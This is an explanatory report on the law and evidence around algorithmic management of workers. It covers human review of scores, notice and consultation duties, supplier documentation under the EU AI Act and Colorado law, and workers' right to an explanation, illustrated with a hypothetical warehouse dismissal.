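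Others would test the person and the software together before anyone relies on them. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of high-risk systems to find out whether reviewers use good advice and reject bad advice. The piece argued that if a system showed biases that oversight could not prevent, nobody should deploy it in that form. It drew on an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The proposal is similar to Green's demand for evidence.

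Such a trial needs a way to tell which decisions are correct. In the Los Angeles study, three trained people labeled every case, which was possible because the requirements are precise. A warehouse could do the same for factual errors, by checking whether managers notice a broken scanner or a missing transfer. To label dismissals as right or wrong, it would first have to define a fair dismissal, and its managers and workers would probably disagree on the definition.

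Green would ban tools that violate fundamental rights and abandon those that nobody can make trustworthy, but he opposes a general ban on government algorithms. If a tool ignores something the decision must take into account, he would have the agency correct the tool or, if that is impossible, stop using it. The warehouse program is simple to correct, because the company can record who works in which aisle and adjust the target. That would help every worker in the heavy aisle, including those whose managers never ring the team leader. But other relevant facts, such as an injury or a bereavement, might also be missing, and no company can list them all in advance.

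### Compared with an unaided manager

Defenders of these tools object that a ban or an override hands the decision back to managers who are biased themselves. Evidence on people deciding without such tools partly supports this objection. The Los Angeles researchers examined 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had granted all of them, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges showed hindsight bias and anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls a decision towards it. Judges also tend to use fewer facts than they think they do. In one bail experiment, a rule with two factors best predicted the decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

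Whether software makes better decisions than judges depends on the software. In a simulation of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a simpler score that courts already use made more errors than judges did and was needlessly harsh.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared all three arrangements in real recruitment, using 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program listed 100 candidates, and the recruiter could consult the list or search the database without it. The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means that women and men were selected at the same rate and a lower figure means that women were selected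 at a lower rate.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Program alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who consulted the list, from the list | 0.791 |
| Recruiter who consulted the list, from her own later searches | 0.876 |
| Recruiter who consulted the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |

Recruiters working alone were biased, but less so than the program. Those who consulted the program's list removed part of its bias, but the candidates they took from it were still slightly less balanced than those chosen by colleagues who had skipped it. The best overall result came from the recruiters' own searches after consulting the list. An employer that only let recruiters approve or reject the program's names would have lost that benefit.

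Differences between the vacancies may explain part of the study's result, because recruiters decided for themselves when to consult the list, often according to how difficult the job seemed. Recruiters were unlikely to be deliberately correcting for sex, since Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them. The ratio compares women and men among all available CVs without establishing who was qualified, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

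The Danish and University of Washington recruitment studies had different results. In the American experiment, a biased AI made even-handed people biased, while in Denmark, biased recruiters became fairer after seeing a list that was more biased than they were. The Danish recruiters were professionals who could leave the list and search 180,000 CVs, whereas the Americans had five CVs and four minutes. A manager deciding on a dismissal resembles the Danish recruiters only if she can check information beyond what the system shows her. She may also know the worker personally, which gives her information that a recruiter lacks and, if they have quarrelled, a motive to ignore it.

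## What must employers tell workers and their representatives?

The woman in the heavy aisle was best placed to catch the warehouse program's mistake. She could have told her manager in the first week that her pick counts were about to drop, but only if she knew that a program was counting them and that she could lose her job over a low score. Notice, which is all that several laws require, means telling workers that a system exists and applies to them. Information about how the system works would include the 60-point threshold and the fact that the score doesn't account for weight. Consultation happens before the company introduces the system and gives workers' representatives a chance to argue for a different design.

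### Data protection law

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an employer that collects personal data from workers must tell them at the time why it wants the data, on what legal ground, who will receive it, how long it will be kept and what rights they have. If the data comes from somewhere else, such as a recruiter's copy of an applicant's online profile, Article 14 requires the employer to give similar information and name the source, normally within a month. Neither duty depends on whether the software is AI or who makes the decisions. A warehouse that collected scanner data without telling its pickers why would break the law even if nobody acted on the data.

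The pickers are less certain to learn how the score works. Both articles require the employer to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences, when it takes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If a manager signs the dismissal letters, the company can argue that Article 22 does not apply, so it must tell workers the purpose of the data but not the threshold. The articles require the fuller information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty, but for other profiling the regulators' guidelines only recommend it as good practice.

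European human rights law also gives weight to advance notice. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a sales engineer whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

None of this requires employers to notify workers' representatives separately. An employer that carries out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned, must seek the views of workers or their representatives only "where appropriate".

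### The AI Act's notice before use

Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer that plans to use a high-risk system at the workplace must first tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Under Article 26(11), anyone who uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must also inform those people of its use. This duty covers job applicants, and it still applies when a manager approves the decision, because it includes systems that only assist.

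DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and termination among the high-risk uses of AI, but employers have to tell workers little about them. Read literally, Article 26(7) would let the warehouse tell its pickers only that it uses a high-risk AI system to evaluate their work, without mentioning the threshold or the possibility of dismissal. If the score is simple arithmetic and not AI, the Act doesn't require the company to give notice.

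Employers don't yet have to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems used in employment. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have the necessary standards and support measures in place. That is a fair reason to postpone rules on accuracy or risk management, which suppliers will find hard to meet without technical standards, but a weak reason to postpone the notice, since an employer needs none to tell its staff that it is scoring them.

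Some workers will wait longer for notice because the Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules begin. The rules apply to these systems only after a significant change in design. A warehouse operator that bought its program in 2026 and never altered it may not have to give notice under Article 26 for years.

### The Platform Work Directive

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) goes much further, but only for people who work through platforms. It covers systems that monitor or evaluate their work and systems that make or support decisions significantly affecting them.

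The platform must disclose which data and actions a monitoring system tracks, including customer ratings, as well as the purpose of the monitoring, how it works and who receives the data. It must disclose what kinds of decision a decision-making system is involved in, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a person's data or behaviour affects the decision. It must also give the grounds for suspending or closing an account, refusing payment or changing someone's contractual status. A courier should be able to learn, for example, whether declined jobs count for more than late deliveries.

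The amount of detail depends on who receives it, and so does the timing.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| People working through the platform | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them; full detail on all relevant systems if they ask | By the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
| Applicants | A concise account of the systems used in the selection | Before the selection starts |
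| Workers' representatives | Full detail on all relevant systems | Before use, before such changes, and on request |
| National authorities | Full detail on all relevant systems | On request |

Platforms must provide all this information in writing and in plain language. They must also tell people about every category of decision that involves automated systems and affects them "in any manner", so even a minor system must at least be listed.

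Article 8 also requires platforms to seek the views of workers and their representatives when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, and to give the representatives the finished assessment. The GDPR lets other employers decide whether to share their assessments with anyone outside management.

Self-employed couriers have weaker collective rights, because Article 15 lets their representatives use the information rights only to protect the couriers' personal data. An association of self-employed couriers could use the full description of a pay algorithm to find out whether the platform handled their data lawfully, but not to bargain over wages, as a union acting for employed couriers could.

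### Notice rules in the United States, Canada and Australia

Under House Bill 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act with effect from 1 January 2026, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it fails to notify an employee that it is using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment. The statute doesn't prescribe the content of the notice, and it leaves the timing and means to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights. It refers only to notifying "an employee", even though it covers recruitment, so whether applicants must be notified depends on those rules. An older Illinois law requires more of employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews. Since 2020, they have had to explain to applicants beforehand how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, and to obtain their consent. New York City's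 law on bias audits also requires notice to candidates.

California has two sets of rules that begin on 1 January 2027. The first comes from the state's privacy agency and applies to businesses above a certain size. Before these businesses use automated technology for a significant decision, including hiring, assigning work and dismissal, they must explain its purpose, the categories of personal data that affect its output and how they use that output. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The warehouse manager who reads only the score would not meet that standard, so the pickers should receive a notice.

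The second is SB 951, which concerns job losses from automation. California already required 60 days' written notice before an employer closes or relocates a site that employs at least 75 people, or lays off 50 or more people there within 30 days. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if the cuts are caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation that replaces jobs, the employer must add the number, occupations and locations of the resulting layoffs, the job functions it will automate and the type of technology. The top of the notice must state that it is for a technology displacement. The notice goes to employees, local authorities and the state's Employment Development Department, which will publish summaries and a statewide total every quarter.

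The main purpose is to count layoffs linked to automation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how these technologies contribute to layoffs. The published totals will have gaps. If the warehouse replaced 60 pickers with robots, it would have to report the automation, but if it replaced 40 and stayed open, it would not. The employer also makes the first judgement about the cause, so one that could blame falling orders has some room to leave automation out. The earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would have covered more, including employers that permanently stop hiring for a job because of AI. The enacted law only calls for the department to report to the legislature on hiring by the start of 2028.

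Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They must also have a written policy on whether, how and why they monitor employees electronically. The policy would cover monitoring through warehouse scanners, but the rule expressly leaves employers free to use the information they collect. Quebec requires a business that makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated processing to tell them so no later than when it communicates the decision.

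From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of decision that programs make alone and the kinds to which programs contribute substantially and directly. The second category prevents a company from leaving a system out just because a manager signs off on its decisions. But the Act exempts private employers' handling of employee records when it relates directly to the employment relationship. A job applicant rejected by software is outside the exemption and should find the system in the policy, while a warehouse employee probably falls within the exemption and would not find the systems used to make decisions about her.

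### A notice for the warehouse

Article 9 of the directive has the strictest content requirements of these rules. If the pickers found their shifts through a platform, the following text would give them the concise account they are entitled to.

> From 1 March we will use a program to score the work of all pickers. Your handheld scanner records what you scan and when, and the program converts your items per hour into a score from 0 to 100. Nothing else affects the score. The program has no data on how heavy the goods are, which aisle you are in or why you stopped. It collects nothing outside your shifts, and customers do not rate you. If your score stays below 60 for three weeks in a row, the program recommends that we dismiss you. It makes no recommendations on any other ground. A manager decides after speaking to you and your team leader. We do not use the score to set pay or shifts, to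 refuse payment or to change your contract. Your team leader, your manager and the personnel office can see your score. The software firm stores it for us, and we delete it after twelve months. If something is slowing you down, tell your team leader now. You can ask the personnel office for a full description of the program at any time, and your representatives already have one. The attached privacy notice explains our legal ground for using this data, your rights over it and how to complain to the data protection authority.

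The sentence about weight would have helped the woman most, but it is the one Article 9 least clearly requires. A platform has to disclose a system's main parameters, but the article doesn't mention facts the system ignores. Employers have their own reason to include those facts. Whoever drafts the notice has to ask the software firm whether the score accounts for heavy goods, and the company may then correct the program before it recommends dismissing anyone. A company that would rather not know could write that the score reflects "a range of performance indicators", but that is too vague to satisfy the directive or help a worker.

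### Do broad notices inform anybody?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 partly because it required notices about even harmless tools. HR Dive also quoted his view that the bill "fails to directly address incidents of misuse". The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) had argued in its letter asking for the veto that SB 7 covered anything that assisted with any employment decision, so employers would have to send notices about simple scheduling software, task allocation tools and security systems. It said that sending so many notices would make each one less useful.

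This is plausible, since most American managers in the OECD's survey reported ten or more algorithmic management tools. A new picker who received ten documents on her first day, along with a contract and a safety manual, would be unlikely to read any of them closely, including the one about dismissal.

The Chamber proposed limiting notices to high-risk decisions, such as termination or discipline, made with "little to no human involvement". That last condition would have excluded the warehouse program, since a manager signs every letter. SB 947, which Newsom did sign, is otherwise close to the Chamber's proposal. According to National Law Review, an employer that relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker must send her a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The employer must tell her that it relied on a system, that a human corroborated the output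 and whom she can contact. The woman in the heavy aisle would get this notice three weeks too late to report the move while it was happening, and she would have to prove it afterwards.

Defenders of early notice reply that nobody can contest a system they don't know about. Employees report far less algorithmic management than managers do, probably in part because some employees don't know the systems are there. But knowing that a system exists is often useless by itself. An applicant in Ontario who reads that the employer uses AI to screen applications can apply anyway or look elsewhere. She doesn't know what the software looks for, so she can't identify an error to correct.

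The overload objection is therefore most convincing against bare notices, which legislatures have found easiest to pass, and much less convincing against notices with a threshold. Overload is a reason to rank systems by their consequences and to describe any that can end someone's job on a separate page. The directive does a version of this by giving workers a short account of the systems that directly affect them and sending the long version to their representatives, who have more time and can bring in an expert. In a workplace without representatives, nobody reads the long version unless a worker asks for it.

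The Chamber also objected that employers, especially small ones, may not know who created a system or which parameters matter, and that the supplier may treat this information as proprietary. Assembly amendments had already partly met this objection by removing several items from the notice, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 7. The remaining difficulty is real, but it supports requiring suppliers to inform employers. An employer that cannot find out what a score measures should not dismiss people over it. The Chamber also feared that notices would reveal how security tools work. This matters for fraud detection, where a dishonest worker who knew the precise threshold could stay below it, but very little for a picking target, which works better if workers know it.

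### Consultation and co-determination

Consultation gives workers' representatives a part in the decision to introduce a system before it is final, while notice and information leave that decision with the employer. The EU's general 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees defines consultation as an exchange of views and dialogue. Each member state applies the directive either to companies with at least 50 employees or to sites with at least 20. It covers decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. The text doesn't mention software, but a decision to introduce a program that can recommend dismissals should qualify.

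Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive expressly requires platforms to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or to change their use substantially. The representatives may choose an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate. If there are no representatives, Article 14 entitles the workers only to written information. Couriers who never meet will find it hard to elect representatives, so Article 20 also requires platforms to provide a private channel, which the platform may not monitor, where workers can contact each other and their representatives.

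Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the pick counts would fall under it with or without AI. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council in a German warehouse could refuse the program until it recorded which aisle people worked in. The company could then take the dispute to the board, which might side with either of them or impose a compromise.

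Since 2021, the Act has also treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council does not have to argue that it needs one. The employer must also hear the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. That hearing would have given the woman a second chance of finding someone who knew about the aisle.

Co-determination has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, and because the employer could not see what they did there, the council had no right under section 87 to block it.

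In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected staff committee before introducing new technology. The committee cannot veto a project, but the employer must wait for its opinion before going ahead. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre enforced this rule against a company that had started what it called a pilot phase of several AI tools while the consultation was still under way. The judge found that the company had begun to implement the tools, because the employees concerned were already using them, at least in part, and suspended them until the consultation ended. A court in Créteil also suspended AI tools in July 2025.

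These rulings make the duty to consult before installing a system enforceable. An employer that installs one first can lose the use of it for weeks or months, which is a more immediate consequence than a fine. The rulings don't oblige the employer to accept any suggestions. A company that waits for the consultation to finish and changes nothing complies with French law, whereas in Germany it would still need an agreement or a ruling from the board.

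Collective bargaining can cover matters that no statute does. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, which ended a strike of nearly five months, requires a company to tell a writer if any material it gives her is AI-generated or contains AI-generated material. The duty applies to each document, so she learns about the draft she is working on, not just that the studio uses AI. The contract also protects writers' pay and credit by not treating AI output as literary material, so a writer who rewrites it is not treated as revising someone else's script. Companies may not require writers to use AI software, and they agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of the technology. The contract ran until 1 May 2026, and a successor followed it. Unlike a statute, which stays in force until repealed, a clause like this lasts only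 if the union keeps it in each round of bargaining.

Aloisi and De Stefano argue in Social Europe that consultation is not enough. Pay, working time, targets and disciplinary rules are traditionally negotiated, but an employer can now set them in software bought from a vendor. The collective agreement then stays in force but no longer determines how people work. They write that representatives who may comment shortly before installation have no real influence, so the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act should promote bargaining over the introduction, design and substantial modification of these systems, including while an existing agreement is running.

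The warehouse fits their description well. Nobody negotiated the 60-point figure, which may even be the program's default setting. If so, the software firm wrote a disciplinary rule for a workforce it had never seen. But bargaining depends on strength, and most couriers and many warehouse workers have no union to negotiate a threshold. Aloisi and De Stefano accept this and propose joint committees for workplaces without representation, along with minimum rights for everyone. A joint committee could not strike, so what it could achieve would depend on what the law let it refuse.

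### Does consultation produce better systems?

Employers often fear that consultation will delay a system and weaken it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, OECD working paper, 2025) describes the most direct test of this, a laboratory experiment in Germany with workers from three manufacturing firms. Participants worked with a simulated algorithmic management system that could be altered in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted on its design.

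They agreed on a design, and the people involved judged that it kept the firm's productivity gains while improving job quality. A comparable outcome in the warehouse might be a target adjusted for weight.

The result is encouraging but modest. It concerns what the stakeholders thought of the design, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. The key points at the top of the Social Europe article omit this qualification and present the productivity gains as preserved, though the article itself is more careful. A simulation cannot show whether output would hold up over a year of real shifts, or whether managers would keep to the agreed design once orders rose. The German setting also matters, because managers there know that a works council can block a monitoring system, which gives them a reason to compromise that managers in Texas or even Paris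 don't have. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

Surveys also suggest that consultation helps. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, an earlier OECD study of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. A Weizenbaum Institute study reported in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* found that German employees' willingness to accept AI often depended on whether the works council was involved. But firms that consult may be better employers in other ways, and their staff might have been just as content without consultation.

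In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms reported consulting workers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. Managers gave these answers, and one whose firm had consulted only supervisors could honestly have said yes. To show that consultation itself improves a system, researchers would need to run a trial in working firms, with some sites consulting workers before they introduce a program and others afterwards, and compare output, injuries and mistaken warnings between the two groups.

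## What must suppliers tell the employers who use their systems?

An employer that uses a supplier's program to score warehouse workers can see the scores and change a few settings, but most of what it can tell its workers or a judge about the program comes from the supplier. A works council can ask for a picking target adjusted for weight only if somebody in the warehouse knows that the score does not account for weight. Oversight also depends on the supplier, because a manager who has never learned that the program counts only items has no particular reason to check a score with the team leader.

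The supplier can disclose that the score uses only item counts and times, but it does not know about the heavy aisle, so somebody at the company has to put the two facts together.

### What the AI Act makes suppliers write down

From 2 December 2027, suppliers of high-risk AI for hiring and managing workers will have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and write instructions for use.

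The technical documentation required by Article 11 is the fullest of these records. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, including what the system is meant to optimise, how much each parameter matters, what the designers assumed about the people it assesses and how they tested the system. The woman's lawyer would want to read it, but suppliers write it for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products. Suppliers of employment systems normally assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the supplier need see the file unless an authority asks for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these duties, also lets small and medium-sized suppliers, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the information on a simplified form.

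Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. The Act specifies what these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, so the supplier of a dismissal program largely decides what to record. A log showing that the manager approved the dismissal 20 seconds after opening the woman's file would be strong evidence of a token review, but a log of final decisions would be no help. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, employers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only if they control them. If the program runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to keep the logs, and the Act does not expressly entitle the employer to a copy.

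Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. The closing points of the article, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, add maintenance, software updates and, where relevant, how employers can collect and interpret the logs. An accuracy figure may mean little here, because it can show that a program counts every item correctly without showing how many of the people it flagged deserved to lose their jobs. The duty to describe foreseeable risks is more useful, because suppliers of warehouse software should foresee that heavy goods slow people down.

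| Record | Who can read it | What can reach the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators that ask for it | Nothing directly |
| Logs | Employer or supplier, depending on who controls them; regulators on request | Entries about her, if she makes a successful request for her data |
| Instructions for use | Employer | A public copy, once the supplier has registered the system |

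Under Annex VIII of the EU AI Act, suppliers of employment systems must enter their instructions for use in a public EU database, along with a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic. A union could therefore read the instructions before the company signs a contract. An individual worker would first need the product's name, which Article 26 does not require her employer to include in its notice to workers.

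### When the employer takes over the supplier's duties

Under Article 25, an employer takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Raising the dismissal threshold from 60 to 70 in the software's settings probably would not count, because the supplier built that setting, but retraining the software on the company's own past dismissals probably would. If a manager starts ranking pickers with an AI tool bought for planning stock, she changes its purpose, and her company must then write the required documentation and instructions.

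The original supplier no longer counts as the supplier of that system, but it must help the company that does. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That is fair to a firm that sold stock-planning software in good faith. But a company that sells a general chatbot and knows that recruiters paste CVs into it can also avoid the duty by prohibiting this in its terms.

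### Colorado's developer duties, before and after the repeal

Colorado's new law should cover the warehouse score because it is not limited to AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires suppliers to give each employer a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. They must also provide the information the employer reasonably needs for its own notices to workers. If they withhold any of that, for instance as a trade secret, they must tell the employer. The duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them.

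Suppliers must also report material updates, which include changes to default settings. If the software firm raised its default dismissal threshold from 60 to 65, it would have to notify every warehouse using the program.

After a dismissal, the employer must let the worker request details such as the program's name, its version and the sources of her data, but only those the supplier has provided. Any gaps in the supplier's information therefore also limit what the worker can request.

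The act replaced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which would have required much more. The legislature argued over the 2024 act for two years and repealed it before it took effect (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

| | 2024 act (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system | None |
| Testing | Describe how the supplier evaluated performance and reduced bias before sale | No rule |
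| Training data | Summaries, plus how the supplier checked sources for bias | Categories, as far as known |
| Discovered discrimination | Tell the attorney general and all known users within 90 days | No specific rule |
| Public statement | Website summary of systems and how the supplier manages the risks | None |
| Updates | Revise the website summary after a substantial modification | Notify each employer within a reasonable time |
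| Trade secrets | May withhold | May withhold, but must tell the employer when it leaves out information needed for notices |

The most serious loss for workers is probably the requirement that suppliers warn employers about discrimination. If one employer had sent a supplier a credible report that its hiring tool marked down older applicants, the 2024 act would have required the supplier to tell every other customer it knew of. Under the new act, the supplier may have to report the same problem as a change to the tool's limitations, but the text is unclear on this.

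Some workers would also have seen the supplier's analysis. *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Lords, 2024) explains that an employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could have avoided several duties if, among other conditions, it gave the people affected an impact assessment completed by the supplier.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that suppliers may keep testing anyway. The new act voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party, so each side needs evidence that it took care. This is plausible, but a supplier that tests for its own defence can keep the results to itself until it needs them in court. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have received a description of the testing when it was choosing or using the tool.

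### A hiring tool built on a language model

Many suppliers now buy the most important part of their product from another company. Suppose the warehouse recruits with a tool that a software firm built on a general-purpose language model, which can do many different tasks and runs on a large AI company's servers. The tool extracts facts from each CV, compares them with the job description and scores the applicant from 0 to 100. A man who left work for three years to care for his father gets 41, and the recruiter never opens his application.

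Under the AI Act, the supplier is the software firm that put the hiring tool on the market, not the AI company whose model did the scoring. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for anyone building a recruitment system, such as which features of a CV the builder assumes will predict good performance. They then examined which questions a firm that relies on someone else's model would struggle to answer.

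Information is first lost at the AI company, which the Act requires to document its model in two versions. The fuller version, described in Annex XI, covers the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices and how the company looked for bias in its training data. Only regulators can ask for it. The software firm receives the Annex XII version, which Punzi and colleagues call a strict subset, with general information about the model and where its data came from. A voluntary EU Code of Practice adds a standard form but largely keeps to the same limits. The software firm therefore may not learn whether anyone checked how the model treats people with career gaps, yet it must still show that the hiring tool complies.

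The firm can find out some of this without the AI company's help. It can delete the three-year gap from the man's CV, run it again and see whether the score rises. If it used an open model, which it could download and inspect, it could also analyse which features drove the score, though Punzi and colleagues acknowledge that even open models are hard to interpret. The firm depends more on the AI company when the model changes. After an update, the same CV might score 55, and last month's tests would no longer be a reliable guide to how the tool scores CVs.

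More information is lost before it reaches the employer. The software firm knows the wording of its prompt and the results of its tests, but the recruiter may see only the score of 41 and the model's written justification. That justification may be fluent and still not match what produced the score. The applicant, the only person in the chain who knows why he stopped working, is told only that the employer uses AI.

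Punzi and colleagues analyse legal texts and have not yet tested their questions on firms that build such tools. Several co-authors work for a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, which would benefit if model developers had to disclose more. The paper's account of what the annexes leave out is still convincing, because anyone can compare the two lists.

Colorado's law may leave a similar gap. A company counts as a developer if it makes a component intended for use in such decisions, but not if someone builds its component into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. An AI company that sells a model for general use may therefore have no duty to tell the software firm anything.

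### What contracts can add

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the software firm and the AI company to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, can recommend standard terms for these agreements, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any. The Act does not require a similar agreement between the software firm and the employer, so the employer has to bargain for anything the instructions leave out.

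When a supplier processes workers' data on an employer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR already requires a contract that allows the employer to inspect and audit the supplier. This right covers data protection, not the fairness of the scores, but it applies to systems that use simple arithmetic as well as to AI.

Public bodies can start from the EU model contractual AI clauses, which a network of public buyers published in 2023 with the Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems turns the Act's requirements on documentation, logging and oversight into promises to the buyer, so a city that uses the clauses can enforce them before the statutory duties begin. The buyer can audit the supplier's compliance, and on request the supplier must help explain an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what change in the input would have changed it. If the man with the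 score of 41 had applied to a city that had signed these clauses, the city could have asked the supplier whether he would have scored higher without the gap.

The template clauses bind a supplier only once it accepts them. Punzi and colleagues see them as a model for dealings between AI companies and the firms that build on their products. A city can reject bidders that refuse the clauses, but a small firm that buys access on standard terms can rarely insist on anything. The city's purchases may still help other employers, because a supplier that has prepared an explanation service for one customer can offer it to the next at little cost. For private contracts, the Society for Computers & Law offers sample clauses that divide responsibilities under the Act.

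Contracts should have a separate clause on notice of model updates, because Colorado requires notice only within a reasonable time, which could be after the change. The clause could require the supplier to give 30 days' warning and keep the old version running meanwhile, so that the software firm could put the same 200 CVs through both versions and compare the scores. Contracts should also specify what the system logs, how long the supplier keeps the logs and how quickly the employer can get them.

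Employers in Colorado should also read the clause on intended use. Goodwin expects suppliers to define intended use carefully, because they are liable for discrimination only when customers use the system as intended. A narrow definition also reduces what suppliers must disclose, since the documentation duties cover only uses for which they marketed, configured or sold the system.

### The suppliers' case for confidentiality

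If a supplier gave its full technical documentation to every customer, competitors would soon have it, because customers change suppliers and share files with consultants. Applicants who knew the exact weights could fill their CVs with the words that score best. Logs on a shared server may contain other companies' data, and separate audits by 500 customers would overwhelm a small supplier. Legislators have accepted much of this reasoning. Both Colorado acts protect trade secrets, as does Article 25 when an original supplier has to help a new one, and Punzi and colleagues agree that such limits on disclosure may be proportionate.

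These are good reasons to withhold source code, model weights and the precise scoring formula, but they hardly apply to information about how the tool behaves. An employer needs to know which inputs the tool uses, which relevant facts it ignores, how its error rates differ between groups and what the last update changed. A competitor could learn much of that by buying a licence and running tests. One independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could examine the system to find out the rest and report to all 500 customers. If a supplier refuses even an audit, the employer can still decide not to use the score for dismissals.

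## What can a worker demand after an automated decision?

Suppose the warehouse has dismissed the woman from the heavy aisle, and the supplier has kept every record the law requires. Those records help her only if she has a right to some of the information in them. She may be able to demand an explanation of the decision, a review by a person, and correction of the decision or the data behind it, sometimes with compensation. Few workers can demand all three. Her rights depend on where she works, whether she found the job through a platform, and how much the software influenced the decision.

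### An explanation under the GDPR

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency objected on grounds of trade secrecy. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

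The agency then gave CK no more information, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received enough. She went to court again. The judge noticed that the information the agency had given her showed a very good credit rating, although she had lost the contract because of the real assessment. He asked the EU's highest court what information the agency had to give her.

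Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced for that person. Article 22 lets people contest such decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The explanation must therefore describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data.

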